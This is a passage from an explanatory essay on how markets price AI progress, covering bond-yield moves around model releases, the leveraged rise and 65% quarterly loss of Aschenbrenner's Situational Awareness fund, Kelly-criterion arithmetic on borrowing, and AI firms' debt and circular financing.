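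They also used forecasts from Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Forecasters moved their date for general AI closer in the weeks around 17 of the releases, and further away in the weeks around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only in the first group. This makes coincidence less likely, though 16 of the 30 releases were in 2025 and their six-week periods overlap heavily.

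The fall in rates is much harder to interpret. In the simplest economic model, it implies that each release made investors expect about 0.05 percentage points less growth a year, or a slightly lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. It would be odd for investors to learn that AI was progressing faster and conclude that the economy would grow more slowly. Maresca's model avoids this problem because in it rates can fall while growth rises.

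Another explanation is that AI makes the US government more creditworthy. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and a co-author (2026) point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make existing government debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. In an earlier set of 17 releases, the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points over fifteen days. They estimate that an increase in expected growth of only about 0.01 percentage points per release would be enough to cause that fall.

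Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, built on the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper and compared closed models, which companies keep to themselves, with open models, which anyone can download. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones. Perhaps investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, which would fit Maresca's account, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

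Bond investors seem to take AI seriously enough for a new model to affect prices outside the technology industry. This is some evidence against Fry's claim that Wall Street was "asleep at the wheel", but it doesn't show whether AI shares are cheap.

### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner has made the best-known attempt to profit from a forecast of AGI. His hedge fund, Situational Awareness, is named after an essay he published in 2024. According to a New Yorker passage quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026), the essay predicted that by 2027 spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget and AI would outperform people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. It also predicted that traditional software firms would struggle. The New Yorker considers all of this to have happened already.

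The Free Press reports that the fund bought shares in companies that build data centres and make chips, and bet against software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit. In March 2026 its largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that generate electricity. Fortune (2026) interpreted the fund's thesis to be that electricity and computing power, rather than algorithms, might be the most valuable assets. By November, Anthropic was the fund's largest private investment.

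Its gains and losses were both unusually large. The table shows how the value of $100 invested at the start of April 2025 would have changed, based on the returns Varun lists and the latest quarterly loss.

| Period | Return | What the $100 became |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | +67% | $167 |
| July to September 2025 | +33% | $222 |
| October to December 2025 | +56% | $346 |
| January to June 2026 | +439% | $1,868 |
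| July to September 2026 | −65% | $654 |

The fund was still up 88.5% for 2026 at the end of September, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). But a percentage return doesn't reflect how much money was in the fund each year. By July 2026 the fund had grown to $45 billion, and Varun puts that month's loss at about $35 billion, the largest trading loss in history. Someone who joined at the end of June had $35 left of every $100 by the end of September and would need a gain of about 186% to break even.

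The fund nearly collapsed because it had borrowed so much. Fortune (2026) reports that it had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. With that much debt across the portfolio, a fall of 20% to 25% would wipe out its investors' money. Then memory-chip shares fell by 30%. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet that it would have to sell. Its bets against software companies didn't make up for the losses, and it sold most of its listed shares to another hedge fund, Citadel.

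#### How borrowing can ruin a correct bet

Aaron Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, thinks the 439% gain should have worried investors. In *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, Brown (2026) generously assumes that a portfolio of AI shares could be expected to earn 40% a year more than cash, with volatility (the size of its swings) of about 50% a year. A formula by the scientist John Kelly gives the exposure that makes money grow fastest in the long run, which is the extra return divided by the square of the volatility. Here that is 0.40 ÷ 0.50² = 1.6, so the fund should hold $1.60 of shares for every dollar of its own. Even then, it should expect to grow by only about 17% in half a year. Brown calculates that it would gain 439% in half a year less than once in a century.

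The same mathematics shows what happens at other levels of borrowing, if the fund keeps adjusting its debt to match its size.

| Shares held per dollar of capital | Typical growth in a year, beyond cash |
|---|---|
| $1.00 (no borrowing) | 32% |
| $1.60 | 38% |
| $3.20 | 0% |
| $4.00 | −33% |

An investor who holds $4.00 of AI shares for every $1 of their own money typically loses a third of that money every year, even if they are right that the shares will beat cash by 40% a year. Large losses do more damage than equally large gains can repair, because after a fall of 50% it takes a rise of 100% to get back to the start. In practice the money is likely to run out sooner, since banks demand repayment of their loans.

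Ordinary savers made the same mistake in 2026. Brown reports that by June South Koreans had borrowed a record $26.4 billion to invest in shares, much of it in those of two memory-chip makers. South Korea's main share index more than doubled in the year to June 22 and then lost about a third of its value.

#### What the record proves

Aschenbrenner deserves credit for his forecasts, which he made publicly and before most professional investors took the subject seriously. His returns are much weaker evidence of skill. If a fund's value swings by about 50% a year, it takes around six years of results to distinguish a real advantage of 40% a year from luck with reasonable confidence, and about a century for an advantage of 10%. The record described above covers a year and a half, and because nearly all of his positions depended on demand for AI, it is closer to one large bet than to many separate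 ones.

A fund that made a similar bet on a technology that failed wouldn't be famous. If a thousand people each borrow heavily to bet on a different idea, a few will make several times their money regardless of what they know, and journalists will write about those few.

The latest results also leave out October's fall in AI shares, as Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* points out. The fund has stopped borrowing and betting against shares, and is hiring a chief risk officer. Aschenbrenner promised investors "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never," according to Dina. But he expects to bet against shares again one day and might borrow again at lower levels. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* describes plans that include trading with borrowed money again.

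In his November letter, Aschenbrenner predicts full superintelligence in 2028 and a combined annualised revenue of more than $1 trillion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2027. Reaching $1 trillion would take, for example, 50,000 companies spending $20 million each. 凤凰网 reports that professional investors generally expect Anthropic to reach $120 billion to $200 billion by then. Even if both companies reached $200 billion, they would fall far short of his forecast. He also predicts that Claude will automate 95% of Anthropic's research by November 2027, but concedes that the curve behind this prediction is an assumption and not a fit to data.

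Elon Musk said that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence but that the timing of investments mattered enormously.

### AI companies' borrowing and the Bank of England's warning

The companies building AI have also borrowed a lot. Halperin told Beckworth that Meta had issued a bond of about $27 billion, which he understood to be the largest investment-grade bond in history. (Ratings agencies consider investment-grade borrowers fairly safe.)

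Borrowing is riskier when the financing is circular, for example when a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. The chipmaker reports higher sales, its shares rise, and it can afford to invest again. This is fine if the AI company eventually finds enough paying customers. If it doesn't, the chipmaker loses its investment and its customer at the same time, and banks that lent to both companies may lose money on both loans.

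Goldman (2025) reported that in October 2025 the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund warned that global markets could face trouble if investors lost their enthusiasm for AI. They did not predict a crash, and many AI shares rose sharply over the following months before falling in July 2026. Investors who sold after the warning missed those gains, but some who had borrowed to buy shares may have lost everything.

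Unlike shareholders, lenders don't share in a borrower's profits. A bond that pays 6% a year pays no more if the borrower builds AGI, but the lender can lose most of its money if the data centre it financed earns too little. AGI could still arrive a few years later, after the borrower has missed interest payments and someone else has bought the data centre cheaply.
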